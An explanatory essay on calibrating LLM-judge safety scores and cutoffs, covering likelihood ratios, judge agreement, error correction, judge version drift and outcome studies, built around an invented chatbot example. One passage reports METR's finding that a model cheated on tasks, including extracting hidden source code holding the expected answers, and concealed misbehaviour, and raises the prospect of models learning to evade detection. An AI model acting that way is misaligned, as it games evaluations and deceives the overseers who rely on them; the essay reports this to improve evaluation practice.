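Bayes' rule shows what the missing premise would contribute. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. In the form that *Bayes at the Bedside* uses for a blood marker in multiple sclerosis:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

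The likelihood ratio of a flag is how many times more likely the cutoff is to flag a case than a non-case, which equals the sensitivity divided by one minus the specificity. In the invented example, a case is a conversation followed by harm within thirty days, and 1% of conversations are assumed to be cases. Nobody has measured this base rate either, and 1% was chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

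| Likelihood ratio of a flag | Odds after the flag | Probability of harm after the flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 5 | 5 to 99 | 4.8% |
| 50 | 50 to 99 | 34% |

With a likelihood ratio of 1, the team knows no more about the risk after a flag than it did before it ran the judge. With a ratio of 50, about one in three flagged conversations precedes harm, and the team should probably phone people. The number 7 and the transcripts are the same in every row, so nobody can tell which row applies without calibration.

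The true ratio could even be below 1. Perhaps the highest scores go mostly to novelists testing a plot about telepathy, while the users in real danger write short, guarded messages that score 4. A flag would then indicate a lower chance of harm. This is plausible, because Jung and colleagues found that models with better scores for sexism and racism tended to behave worse.

The probability of harm after a flag depends as much on the base rate as on the likelihood ratio. If harm follows one conversation in 10,000 instead of one in 100, a likelihood ratio of 50 raises the probability only to about 0.5%. Even a team that knew the ratio would need to know how common the harm is to turn a flag into a probability.

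### A score below the cutoff

Like a flag, the absence of one is uncertain evidence, and it may offer little reassurance. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* gives the likelihood ratio of a negative result as one minus the sensitivity, divided by the specificity. The ratio runs from 0, which rules the disease out, to 1, which leaves the probability of disease unchanged.

A team can't work out this second ratio from the first. The next table shows three invented cutoffs applied to 10,000 conversations, 100 of which are followed by harm. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 5 at every cutoff.

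| Flagged, of the 100 that harm follows | Flagged, of the other 9,900 | Probability of harm if flagged | Probability of harm if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99 | 4.8% | 0.96% |
| 50 | 990 | 4.8% | 0.56% |
| 95 | 1,881 | 4.8% | 0.06% |

In the top row, a conversation without a flag is almost as risky as an average one, because the cutoff misses 95 of the 100 cases. In the bottom row, an unflagged conversation is much less risky than average. If nobody has measured the cutoff's sensitivity, a report that "98% of conversations passed" could describe either row.

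Models can also stay below a cutoff for reasons unrelated to safety. AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives AI agents harmful tasks, scores how much of each task the agent completes, so an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails counts as safe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, an audit of AgentHarm and three other benchmarks. A more capable agent that attempted the same tasks would get a worse score.

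A model may also have learned to hide its behaviour. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and reported that it cheated on tasks and concealed misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that these habits were so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. If future models showed much less of this behaviour, METR might become more worried about catastrophic misalignment, since the models might have learned to evade detection. A fall in the number of flags could therefore mean that models misbehave less or that they hide it better, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

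### What a yes-or-no verdict throws away

A cutoff of 7 treats scores of 7 and 10 alike. This loses information about risk, because a likelihood ratio can be calculated for a single score or a range of scores as well as for a positive or negative result (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019, *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*).

Suppose that 70 of the 1,040 flagged conversations in the middle row of the table above scored 10, and that harm followed 20 of those. The other 970 scored from 7 to 9, and harm followed 30. The probability of harm is then 29% for a score of 10 and 3% for a score from 7 to 9. A team that knows only that a conversation was flagged would estimate 4.8%, which is wrong for nearly every flagged conversation. Once the team has outcome data, it can recover the difference only if it kept the scores as well as the verdicts.

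Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, works out which changes disappear completely when a judge reports only pass or fail. The analysis treats each verdict as a hidden score that the judge compares with one cutoff. Now multiply every score's distance from the cutoff by the same positive number:

new score = cutoff + d × (old score − cutoff)

With a cutoff of 7 and d = 2, scores of 5, 6 and 8 become 3, 5 and 9. The scores are now twice as far apart, but none has crossed the cutoff, so every verdict stays the same. Collecting more verdicts can't reveal this stretch, even if the judge applies several criteria and someone studies how the verdicts are related.

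A second cutoff reveals the stretch. If the judge also separates scores below 4 from the rest, the conversation that moved from 5 to 3 changes grade. Cole proves that when the scores follow a normal distribution, three grades with two fixed cutoffs are enough to rule out every stretch of this kind. Cole also tested seven criteria on two sets of science and mathematics problems, constructing one stretch for each criterion on each set. All 14 were undetectable with two grades but became detectable with three. With 1,024 outputs and a stretch of 1.5, an idealised test given both exact distributions would have detected each one at least 96.5% of the time.

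Cole advises keeping at least three grades, such as "not met", "partially met" and "fully met". This takes almost no extra work when the judge already produces them. The evidence is limited because Cole built the stretches on purpose, had not validated the judge against people, and found that the underlying model did not fit a third set of tasks, about health. However many grades there are, a change within one grade also stays hidden.

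Finer scores don't help distinguish a real improvement from a change that raises every criterion in the same way, which can happen when a model learns to sound competent. Cole constructed two cases with identical tables of grades, although the predicted share of correct answers differed by about 18 percentage points. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the judge. Cole therefore treats an unexpected shift in the grades as a reason to inspect the answers, not as a diagnosis.

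### When the verdict depends on the judge or the scoring rule

If a crossing reflected harm, it should still occur when a different judge scores the results, but often it doesn't. Much of the evidence comes from red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of their harmful aims that a judge counts as achieved. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study that scored the same kind of attack with two automatic judges.

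| Judge | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 24% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 36% |

Haiku is safer than Sonnet when judged by the fixed rules, but less safe when judged by ChatGPT. A project that rejected every model above 50% would have accepted both models using the fixed rules, but rejected Haiku using ChatGPT's judgement.

Even a single judge with a respectable accuracy can produce a false difference. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the rate that a judge will report on average:

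reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose two models each have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge is right 80% of the time about both. The reported rates can still differ if the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two models. For example, if it catches 76% of one model's successes and counts 16% of its failures as successes, the reported rate is 46%. If it catches 90% of the other model's successes and counts 30% of its failures as successes, the reported rate is 60%. Publishing the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, so the testers would have to publish how often it makes each kind of mistake on each model.

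A success rate also depends on how successes are counted. In another study that Chouldechova and colleagues examine, a new method had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. The study generated 392 answers with the new method and counted a success if the one that a scoring model picked was harmful, but it generated only one answer with the older method. A model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 98% chance of giving at least one in 392 tries. Neither way of counting is wrong, since a determined person will try more than once, but a cutoff set for one doesn't apply to the other.

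Sometimes a prompt is wrongly labelled harmful, before any judge has seen an answer. One widely used set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Its category for political activities has ten prompts that supposedly break OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues compared these with the rules and found that answering one would clearly be a violation, seven would be borderline and two would clearly be fine.

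METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how wide the range can be. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR therefore had to decide how to score the tasks on which the model cheated.

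| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule is defensible, because a model that cheats hasn't done the task as set but may still have been able to. Suppose a safety policy set a capability threshold of 40 hours. The model would be below it under the usual rule and above it under the other two. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities to conclude that the model did not reach the critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. A team that has to make a decision with an unstable number could reasonably rely on other evidence too.

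### Two audits of safety benchmarks

Wang and colleagues asked whether a developer could use one agent-safety benchmark in place of another. They ran four benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, using the official code. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe).

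Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model can get a decent F1 without reading them. Answering "unsafe" every time gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, for an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, even though they could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A pass mark of 0.65 would have rejected those five and passed a model that always answers "unsafe". The model best at recognising harmless records, o3-mini, scored 0.702, barely higher than always answering "unsafe". Balanced accuracy, which weights safe and unsafe records equally, gives that strategy 0.5, the same as random guessing.

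Which models looked safest also depended on the benchmark. Eighteen models completed R-Judge, AgentHarm and InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys instructions planted in its data. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89, but called 96% of R-Judge's harmless records unsafe. GPT-4.1-nano came first on InjecAgent and thirteenth on AgentHarm. With a hypothetical pass mark of 0.8, two models would pass AgentHarm, nine would pass InjecAgent and none would pass both.

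Wang and colleagues expected some disagreement because the benchmarks test different behaviours, and they don't conclude that any benchmark is invalid. They also report that an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge among seven models (a correlation of −0.64) disappeared when they tested 18 (+0.02). About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 would have shown a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

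The researchers did find one benchmark, AgentHarm, whose scores agreed with an outside test. After they adjusted for general knowledge, it correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests. Both tests score harmful compliance, so this is evidence that AgentHarm measures what it is supposed to measure, which supports premise 2 in the list above. It doesn't support premise 3, because none of the outside tests estimates harm in deployment, as the researchers acknowledge.

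Stewart and colleagues examined HELM Safety, a Stanford University leaderboard that combines several datasets into a single score. Four of the datasets could plausibly measure a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of these, the 81 models passed between 92% and 94% of the items on average, so a high score on them barely distinguishes one model from another. Only HarmBench, where the average was 67%, still separated the models well.

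The researchers then tested whether HarmBench measures a single ability. They fitted statistical models that estimate each item's difficulty and each AI model's ability, and checked how well these predicted results they had held back. In all five trials, statistical models with three separate abilities predicted the results better than those with one. The three abilities corresponded to refusing direct requests, refusing requests embedded in a longer scenario, and not reproducing copyrighted text. Whether an AI model recites a song depends largely on whether it memorised the song in training, which has little to do with refusing to help with a poisoning. Even with the copyright items removed, two abilities predicted the results somewhat better than one.

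This matters for a cutoff because different failures can produce the same score. Of the 398 HarmBench items in the audit, 100 concern copyright and 56 concern chemical or biological harm. A model that fails every copyright item and nothing else scores 75%, as does a model that fails every chemical and biological item and 44 others. A cutoff at 80% would flag both models without distinguishing between them, although the second is much more worrying.

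Stewart and colleagues accept that a combined score can rank models on overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes. Their audit needed its own cutoff, so they counted an item as passed only if both of HELM's judge models gave it full marks. They acknowledge that this strict rule discards gradations that another cutoff might have revealed.

### Picking the cutoff after seeing the results

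An uncalibrated cutoff is easy to move, and a team that has already seen its scores may move it without intending to mislead anyone. Suppose the invented team compares two versions of its chatbot on 1,000 conversations each. The old version has 40 conversations that score 7 or more and 100 that score 6 or more. The new version has 30 and 120. The new version has a quarter fewer conversations at or above a cutoff of 7 but a fifth more at or above a cutoff of 6, so the choice of cutoff determines which version looks better.

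Outcome data don't remove the problem if the team uses the same data to choose the cutoff and to report how well it works. Research on depression questionnaires has measured the resulting bias. The PHQ-9 asks nine questions about symptoms of depression, and its traditional cutoff is 10. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, pooled 100 studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 had major depression according to a diagnostic interview. They treated the pool as a complete population in which they knew the right answer. The best cutoff in it was 8, by the common method of maximising the sum of sensitivity and specificity. (The pool mixed different kinds of interview, so this 8 is not a recommendation for clinics.)

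They then drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people and looked for the best cutoff in each, as researchers running a small study would. The best cutoff ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% of the samples gave 8, although every sample came from the same population. The samples also overstated the questionnaire's sensitivity by 6.4 percentage points on average. Choosing the best cutoff in a sample favours one that did well there partly by chance, which inflates its measured accuracy.

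Larger samples reduced the error, but with 1,000 people the best cutoff still ranged from 5 to 11 and the overstatement was still 1.8 points. Fixing the cutoff at 8 in advance kept the average sensitivity within one point of the true value at every sample size, even with 100 people.

Real studies are closer in size to the small samples. An earlier review that Levis and colleagues describe covered 172 studies of depression questionnaires, with a median of 194 participants and about 20 cases of depression. About three quarters found a "best" cutoff that differed from the standard one, and 40% of those recommended using it for their own population. The researchers may have believed that their patients were different, but chance could have produced the same result.

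The invented team can avoid most of this by writing down its cutoff before it scores the conversations it will report on. If it needs data to choose the cutoff, it can use one set of conversations to choose it and report on a fresh set. It should also publish the results at every score from 1 to 10, as Levis and colleagues recommend for questionnaires, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the cutoff of 7. These precautions prevent the team from choosing a cutoff that flatters its results, but a cutoff chosen in advance can still have no known link to harm.

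### What an uncalibrated cutoff can still do

Requiring outcome data for every cutoff would be a mistake, because several useful jobs don't depend on premise 3 at all.

A cutoff can help rank models even when its link to harm is unknown. If 30% of one model's conversations score 7 or more and 3% of another's do, a developer who dislikes the behaviour has a good reason to prefer the second model. The comparison requires the same prompts, the same counting rule and a judge that makes similar errors on both models. The second model should also have the lower rate at cutoffs of 6 and 8. Even then, the comparison doesn't show that the second model is safe enough to release.

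It can also catch regressions, where a new version of a system does worse than the last. The team has to keep everything except the chatbot fixed, including the judge model's version and prompt, and run enough conversations to tell a real rise from chance. Chance could easily produce a rise from 10 flags in 500 conversations to 15 in 500, but not a rise from 10 to 60. A real rise is a good reason to stop and find out what changed, even if the team doesn't know whether any user would have come to harm. It doesn't show how much more dangerous the new version is.

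The invented cutoff of 7 is probably best used to choose conversations for people to read. For that purpose, flagged conversations only have to be worrying more often than randomly chosen ones. The team can check this by having its readers also review a random sample from below the cutoff, without telling them which conversations were flagged. If the readers find worrying conversations just as often in that sample, the flag is no better than random selection. Even if the flag passes this check, the share of conversations flagged is not an estimate of how many users the chatbot harms.

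A single flagged conversation can also be useful without a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of red teaming from their criticism, because one example can prove that a behaviour is possible. If a reader opens a flagged transcript and finds the chatbot advising a user to confront neighbours he believes are broadcasting his thoughts, the team knows that its chatbot can do this. The transcript would be equally good evidence if the judge model had given it a 4, but it would not have been flagged and nobody would have read it.

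## Checking the score before setting the cut

A cutoff can't be more reliable than the score it is applied to. If a judge model gives the same conversation a 6 on one run and an 8 on the next, the invented team's verdict flips between runs, and moving the cutoff only changes which conversations flip. Before debating where to set the cutoff, the team should compare the judge's scores with those from a second run of the same judge, with those of other judge models, and with the ratings of qualified people, who for delusions would probably be psychiatrists. A judge's scores can match across runs and across models but still differ from the qualified people's ratings.

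### Agreement with itself and with other judges

For the first comparison, the team only has to run the judge again. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested this with several models on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot conversations. The most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Consistency also depended on which quality was being rated. On summaries, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 were consistent about coherence but very inconsistent about fluency, so a team has to test its judge on its own question.

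Averaging several runs makes a score steadier but not necessarily more accurate. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade student essays in Portuguese and English, at least three times per essay. One or two runs were enough for a reproducible score. But even with repeated runs, the models were less accurate than a second trained human grader on three of the four sets of English essays.

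In the same study, every model's scores on the Portuguese essays, marked from 0 to 1000, correlated about equally well with the human scores (between 0.47 and 0.56). But the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart, which has a large effect on who passes.

### Agreement beyond chance

Comparing a judge with people needs some care when flags are rare. Imagine that the judge flags 5 conversations in 100 and a psychiatrist flags a different 5. They agree on the 90 that neither of them flagged, so their agreement is 90%, although they don't agree on a single case. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

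kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two each assigned the same number of flags at random, they would agree 90.5% of the time, which is the chance agreement. Kappa is therefore −0.05, slightly worse than chance, while perfect agreement would give 1.

Cohen's kappa works for two raters who both rate every item. In its basic form, it treats a disagreement between 6 and 7 as being as serious as one between 1 and 10. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can take any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and can count large gaps as worse than small ones, so it suits several psychiatrists rating on a scale from 1 to 10.

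Researchers often interpret these numbers with labels from Landis and Koch, who called a kappa above 0.41 "moderate" and one above 0.61 "substantial". Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, objects that the labels come from behavioural science with human raters and have "no special authority in AI evaluation". Caban proposes stricter minimum levels of alpha that depend on the use:

| Use of the evaluation | Minimum alpha |
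|---|---|
| Exploring what a model can do | 0.67 |
| Scoring safety, bias, fairness or risk | 0.70 |
| Deciding on deployment, compliance or regulatory reports | 0.80 |

Requiring more agreement when more depends on the result makes sense, but these levels aren't tied to outcomes either. The 0.67 comes from Krippendorff's own guidance, and Caban marks the other two as proposals. Caban also describes a related minimum, for how well simulated users match real ones, as a round-number convention. No data show that decisions go wrong less often at an alpha of 0.80 than at 0.75. The levels are themselves project-defined cutoffs, but falling below one is still a useful reason to make a weaker claim.

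Caban and three language models independently classified 55 papers on AI evaluation. They agreed well on which agreement statistic each paper reported (an alpha of 0.834) but much less on whether that statistic suited the study (0.536). Caban therefore puts most weight on the finding that 26 of the 55 papers reported no agreement statistic corrected for chance. Caban also estimates that 80% of the papers fell short in some way, with a range of 61% to 84%.

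Human raters have to agree with one another before a team can use their ratings as the standard for a judge. Caban cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated language models' responses on mental health, and their agreement was worse than chance, with an alpha of −0.203. Caban recommends defining more clearly what the raters are looking for rather than lowering the required level of agreement. The invented team might face the same problem, since two psychiatrists could easily disagree on whether "that must be frightening" encourages a delusion.

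### Errors near the cutoff

A judge can have a respectable kappa and still be unreliable on the cases that matter. In this invented set of 1,000 conversations, the judge and a panel of psychiatrists each flag 60.

| Judge's score | Conversations | Same verdict from judge and panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 900 | 900 |
| 5 to 8 | 80 | 40 |
| 9 or 10 | 20 | 20 |

Overall agreement is 96% and kappa is 0.65, which Landis and Koch would call substantial. But for scores between 5 and 8, the judge does no better than a coin toss. Nearly all of the agreement comes from the easy conversations. A cutoff of 6 or 8 would fall in the range where the judge is unreliable.

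A random sample of 200 conversations would contain only about 16 from that stretch, too few to reveal much. The team could instead have the psychiatrists label all 80 conversations in the stretch, all 20 of the highest-scoring ones and a random 60 of the other 900. To estimate overall error rates, it would then have to count each of those 60 as 15 conversations. If the psychiatrists found one missed case among the 60, the estimated sensitivity would fall from 67% to 53%.

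The psychiatrists should not see the judge's verdicts while labelling, because seeing a verdict pulls human labels towards it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict.

### Ratings of depression

Extra labels near the cutoff don't replace labels elsewhere, because a judge can also be wrong about clear cases. The best evidence comes from *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026). Lin used interviews with 189 people who had filled in the PHQ-8, and had eleven open models estimate each person's score from the transcript. The PHQ-8 is an eight-question version of the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, with the same usual cutoff of 10.

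Lin varied the wording of the request, whether the model received the whole conversation or only the participant's words, and the method for turning its answers into a score. Lin treated each of the resulting 880 combinations as a separate rater. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in the summed symptom scores, while stable differences between participants explained only 10.5%. No participant got the same verdict from all 880 raters.

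Restricting the comparison to reasonably accurate raters helped little. Lin measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a rater gives a higher score to a random person above the questionnaire's cutoff than to a random person below it. Guessing gives 0.5. Two randomly chosen raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 still disagreed on the verdict for 40% of participants. When these raters judged people who reported few or no symptoms, they flagged them 35% of the time, so the problem extended well beyond borderline cases.

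Most of the disagreement came from some raters scoring everyone higher than others did. Two models with almost the same AUC show the effect for 100 people, of whom 30 are above the questionnaire's cutoff:

| Model | AUC | People flagged | Missed, of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.81 | 24 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 80 | 1 |

Lin found that resetting each rater's cutoff with 40 labelled participants, so that the rater flagged about the right share of people, raised average accuracy from 61% to 75% and halved the disagreement between raters to 20%. The remaining disagreement arose because the raters ranked people differently. Even when each rater had to pick the same number of people, two raters still differed on about one person in five.

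The main results held up in 86 new interviews, where the disagreement was again 40%. But all the models were fairly small, with at most 21 billion parameters, and they answered without writing out any reasoning. The larger models in ordinary use may do better, since Lin found that the larger models in the study ranked people more accurately. The questionnaire is also a self-report, not a diagnosis, and no clinicians rated the transcripts for comparison.

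### Scores in the wrong order

Resetting the cutoff can't help if harmless items score higher than harmful ones. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 20 methods of scoring harmful answers for this problem. It paired each harmful request with four harmful answers and eight harmless ones. The harmless answers were refusals and other safe replies, answers to a different question, a repetition of the request, and empty promises such as "Sure, here is a step-by-step guide" with no guide after it. A method got half the credit for scoring all four harmful answers above the safe ones, and the rest for also scoring them above the irrelevant and useless ones.

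The best language model with a judging prompt scored 0.750 out of 1. ROUGE, a much older method that counts the words an answer shares with a reference answer, scored 0.823. The judges recognised refusals well but misjudged answers that promised help without giving any. One judging prompt includes an explicit statement that such answers are safe, yet the judge gave them an average of 0.961 on a scale from 0 to 1.

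A judge using another prompt scored answers from 1 to 5. Answers that only repeated the request averaged 4.66, while harmful answers obtained with one type of jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's safety training) averaged 4.01. A cutoff low enough to catch most of those harmful answers would also flag most of the repetitions.

Despite these results, counting words with ROUGE wouldn't suit the invented team, because ROUGE needs a harmful reference answer for every request, and nobody has those for real conversations. The judging prompts also all ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and newer judges may make fewer errors. The team can still borrow the design and check that its judge gives a lower score to a chatbot that repeats a delusion in order to question it than to one that endorses it.

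### Correcting a flag rate for the judge's errors

A team that has measured its judge's sensitivity and specificity against human labels can correct the overall share of flagged conversations. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for screening tests. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive it for judge models by solving the formula for a judge's reported rate for the true rate:

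true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the invented judge flags 12% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the true rate is 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. In 1,000 conversations, about 93 encourage a delusion, and the judge catches 75 of them. It also flags 45 of the other 907, for a total of 120. "True" here means what the human raters would have said, not whether anyone came to harm. The correction applies only to the total, so it doesn't identify which 45 flags are wrong.

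*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a GPT-5.4 judge that decides whether two reviewers of a scientific paper made the same criticism. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. With those figures, the correction lowers an observed rate of 5% to about 2% but leaves a rate of 20% unchanged, because at that rate the false positives and false negatives cancel out. The paper reports both raw and corrected rates, and its main conclusions are the same with either.

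#### The added uncertainty

Sensitivity and specificity are estimates too, so a corrected rate is less certain than it looks. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that accounts for this. If the invented team estimated the judge's error rates from 200 conversations that psychiatrists had labelled, 100 as encouraging a delusion and 100 as not, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 2% to 15%. An interval for the raw 12% that ignores the judge's errors would run from 10% to 14%, which is narrower but excludes the best estimate of the true rate, 9.3%.

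Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, because the great majority of conversations are harmless and even a small error rate among them produces many false flags. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for allocating labels, the team would label about four harmless conversations for each harmful one.

The psychiatrists could also estimate the rate without the judge. If they labelled 200 conversations drawn at random and found the same rate of 9.3%, the interval would be about 5% to 13%, narrower than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge beats direct labelling for the same number of human labels. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least about 85% on both, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but GPT-4.1-mini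 was good enough on an easier benchmark. The invented team may therefore get a better estimate of the overall rate by using human labels alone.

#### When the correction fails

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for a judge that flags at random. With a poor judge, the divisor is close to zero, so small errors in the estimates cause large errors in the result.

The corrected rate can be negative. If the invented judge flagged only 4% of conversations, less than the 5% false-positive rate implied by its specificity, the corrected rate would be −1.3%. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, where one specificity was estimated from only three labelled items.

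If a judge flags no defects, its count can't be corrected for the ones it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of transactions by AI agents in which the judge found no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. The paper also warns against mixing units. For example, a sensitivity measured on whole conversations can't be used to correct a rate counted per message.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same errors on the new conversations as on the labelled ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how the correction can make an estimate worse when this assumption is false. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it scored 12.7 points lower on the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large. Correcting both scores with a single set of error rates widened that gap to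 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so the shared correction magnified the error in the comparison.

Fiedler got better results with a method that starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge only to refine them. It put Gemma ahead, but by too much. Lee and colleagues object that methods of this kind are biased when harmful cases are more or less common in the labelled set than in the conversations being measured. A team can avoid this bias by drawing the labelled set at random from those conversations.

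### When the judge changes

A new version of the judge can change which conversations a cutoff flags, even if the number stays the same. If the new version scores every conversation one point lower, a cutoff of 7 flags only conversations that used to score 8 or higher, and the chatbot seems to have improved even if it hasn't changed.

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score shifted in all five, by up to 133 points out of 1000. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. They kept the prompt fixed and had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Qwen became more lenient. Gemma became stricter on the test items but showed no clear shift on a broader set of proposals.

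The worst update was to Mistral Small. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the selection changed when the researchers picked the top 30%. It still wrote a different, specific explanation for each proposal, so someone who read a few explanations would probably not have noticed the problem. Its scores still separated good computer code from bad.

A new prompt can have the same effect as a new model. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates a silent change of policy by telling a judge to always choose the lower score "when torn between two adjacent scores". In Lin's study, reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points. Running one model in a compressed form with different software changed a median of 21% of its verdicts.

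The invented team can test for such changes with a fixed set of transcripts that psychiatrists have already labelled. It should take them from real conversations, include plenty that score from 5 to 8, and score the whole set with the old and the new judge. Running the old judge twice shows how much of the difference is ordinary noise. Zhang and Yang estimate that such a test takes about 200 calls to the judge, and they recommend a different response to each kind of change:

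- If all the scores move by a similar amount, the team can adjust the cutoff. When transcripts that used to get a 7 now get a 6, the equivalent cutoff is 6.
- If the transcripts change order, no new cutoff will restore the old verdicts. The team has to rescore its earlier conversations with the new judge before comparing them with later ones.
- If most of the scores bunch together at one value, the team should not use the new judge.

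A company may change a hosted model without notice, and regularly rescoring a smaller set can detect this. In Sunkavalli's tests, rescoring 20 fixed essays caught four of the five version changes, and catching the smallest change took about 100. Adjusting the scores to match human-graded essays cut the share of essays wrongly failed at a pass mark from 56% to 10% in the worst case. If the share of flagged conversations rises while the scores on the fixed transcripts stay the same, the team should look for a change in the chatbot or its users, because the judge is probably not the cause.

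## Calibrating the score against observed outcomes

If a judge model's scores are steady and match psychiatrists' ratings, the invented team can use them to identify conversations that encourage delusions. To find out whether anyone is harmed afterwards, the team has to follow the users. In a calibration study, researchers record each score, measure the outcome later, and calculate how often the outcome follows each score. The results would supply premise 3 of the team's argument, the factor by which harm is more common after high scores.

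### Planning the study

The team first defines the harm by specifying who gets hurt, how, how badly and by when. "The user gets worse" is too vague, because two people could read the same file and disagree about whether it happened. "Within thirty days of the conversation, the user or someone he attacks needs medical treatment for an injury" is narrow, but the team can check it. The team could record harms it leaves out, such as lost jobs and broken marriages, as a second outcome. The team should write the definition down before anyone looks at the results, because redefining harm afterwards is as easy as moving the cutoff.

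Next, the team needs a measurement close to that harm. A psychiatrist's rating of the transcript is easy to get but covers only the conversation. A questionnaire for the user is closer, although a man who thinks his neighbours are broadcasting his thoughts may not see confronting them as a problem. His sister may give a better account. Hospital records are closest, but the team needs consent to see them, and the records omit injuries that people treat at home. Combining records with interviews is probably best.

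The sample has to cover the whole range of scores. If the team follows up only the flagged conversations, it won't learn how often harm follows the others, so it can't tell whether the risk differs between the two groups.

The people who assess the outcomes should not know the scores. Suppose interviewers press harder when they know that a conversation was flagged for a high score, and so discover 90% of the harms among flagged users but only 50% among the rest. Flagged conversations will then look 1.8 times as risky as the others even if the true risk is the same.

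Acting on the flags also distorts the result. If staff phone every user whose conversation scores 9 or 10 and prevent half of the injuries, the observed risk at those scores will be only half the true risk. Some of the diabetes researchers left out people with diagnosed diabetes for a similar reason. The team can avoid this by scoring conversations from before it flagged anything and finding out what happened to those users.

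Finally, the team has to count people and not just conversations. If one man has fifty conversations in the month before he attacks a neighbour, counting by conversation would record that one attack as fifty harms. The simplest remedy is to sample one conversation at random from each user.

### Outcome rates and the ROC curve

Suppose the team does all this for 10,000 users, with one conversation each. These invented results replace the base rate of 1% assumed earlier.

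| Score | Conversations | Followed by harm | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 6,000 | 12 | 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| 4 to 6 | 3,000 | 18 | 0.6% | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| 7 to 8 | 800 | 16 | 2% | 1.2% to 3.2% |
| 9 to 10 | 200 | 20 | 10% | 6.6% to 14.9% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better than the simplest method when an outcome is rare. With an observed rate p among n conversations, and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, it is:

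(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

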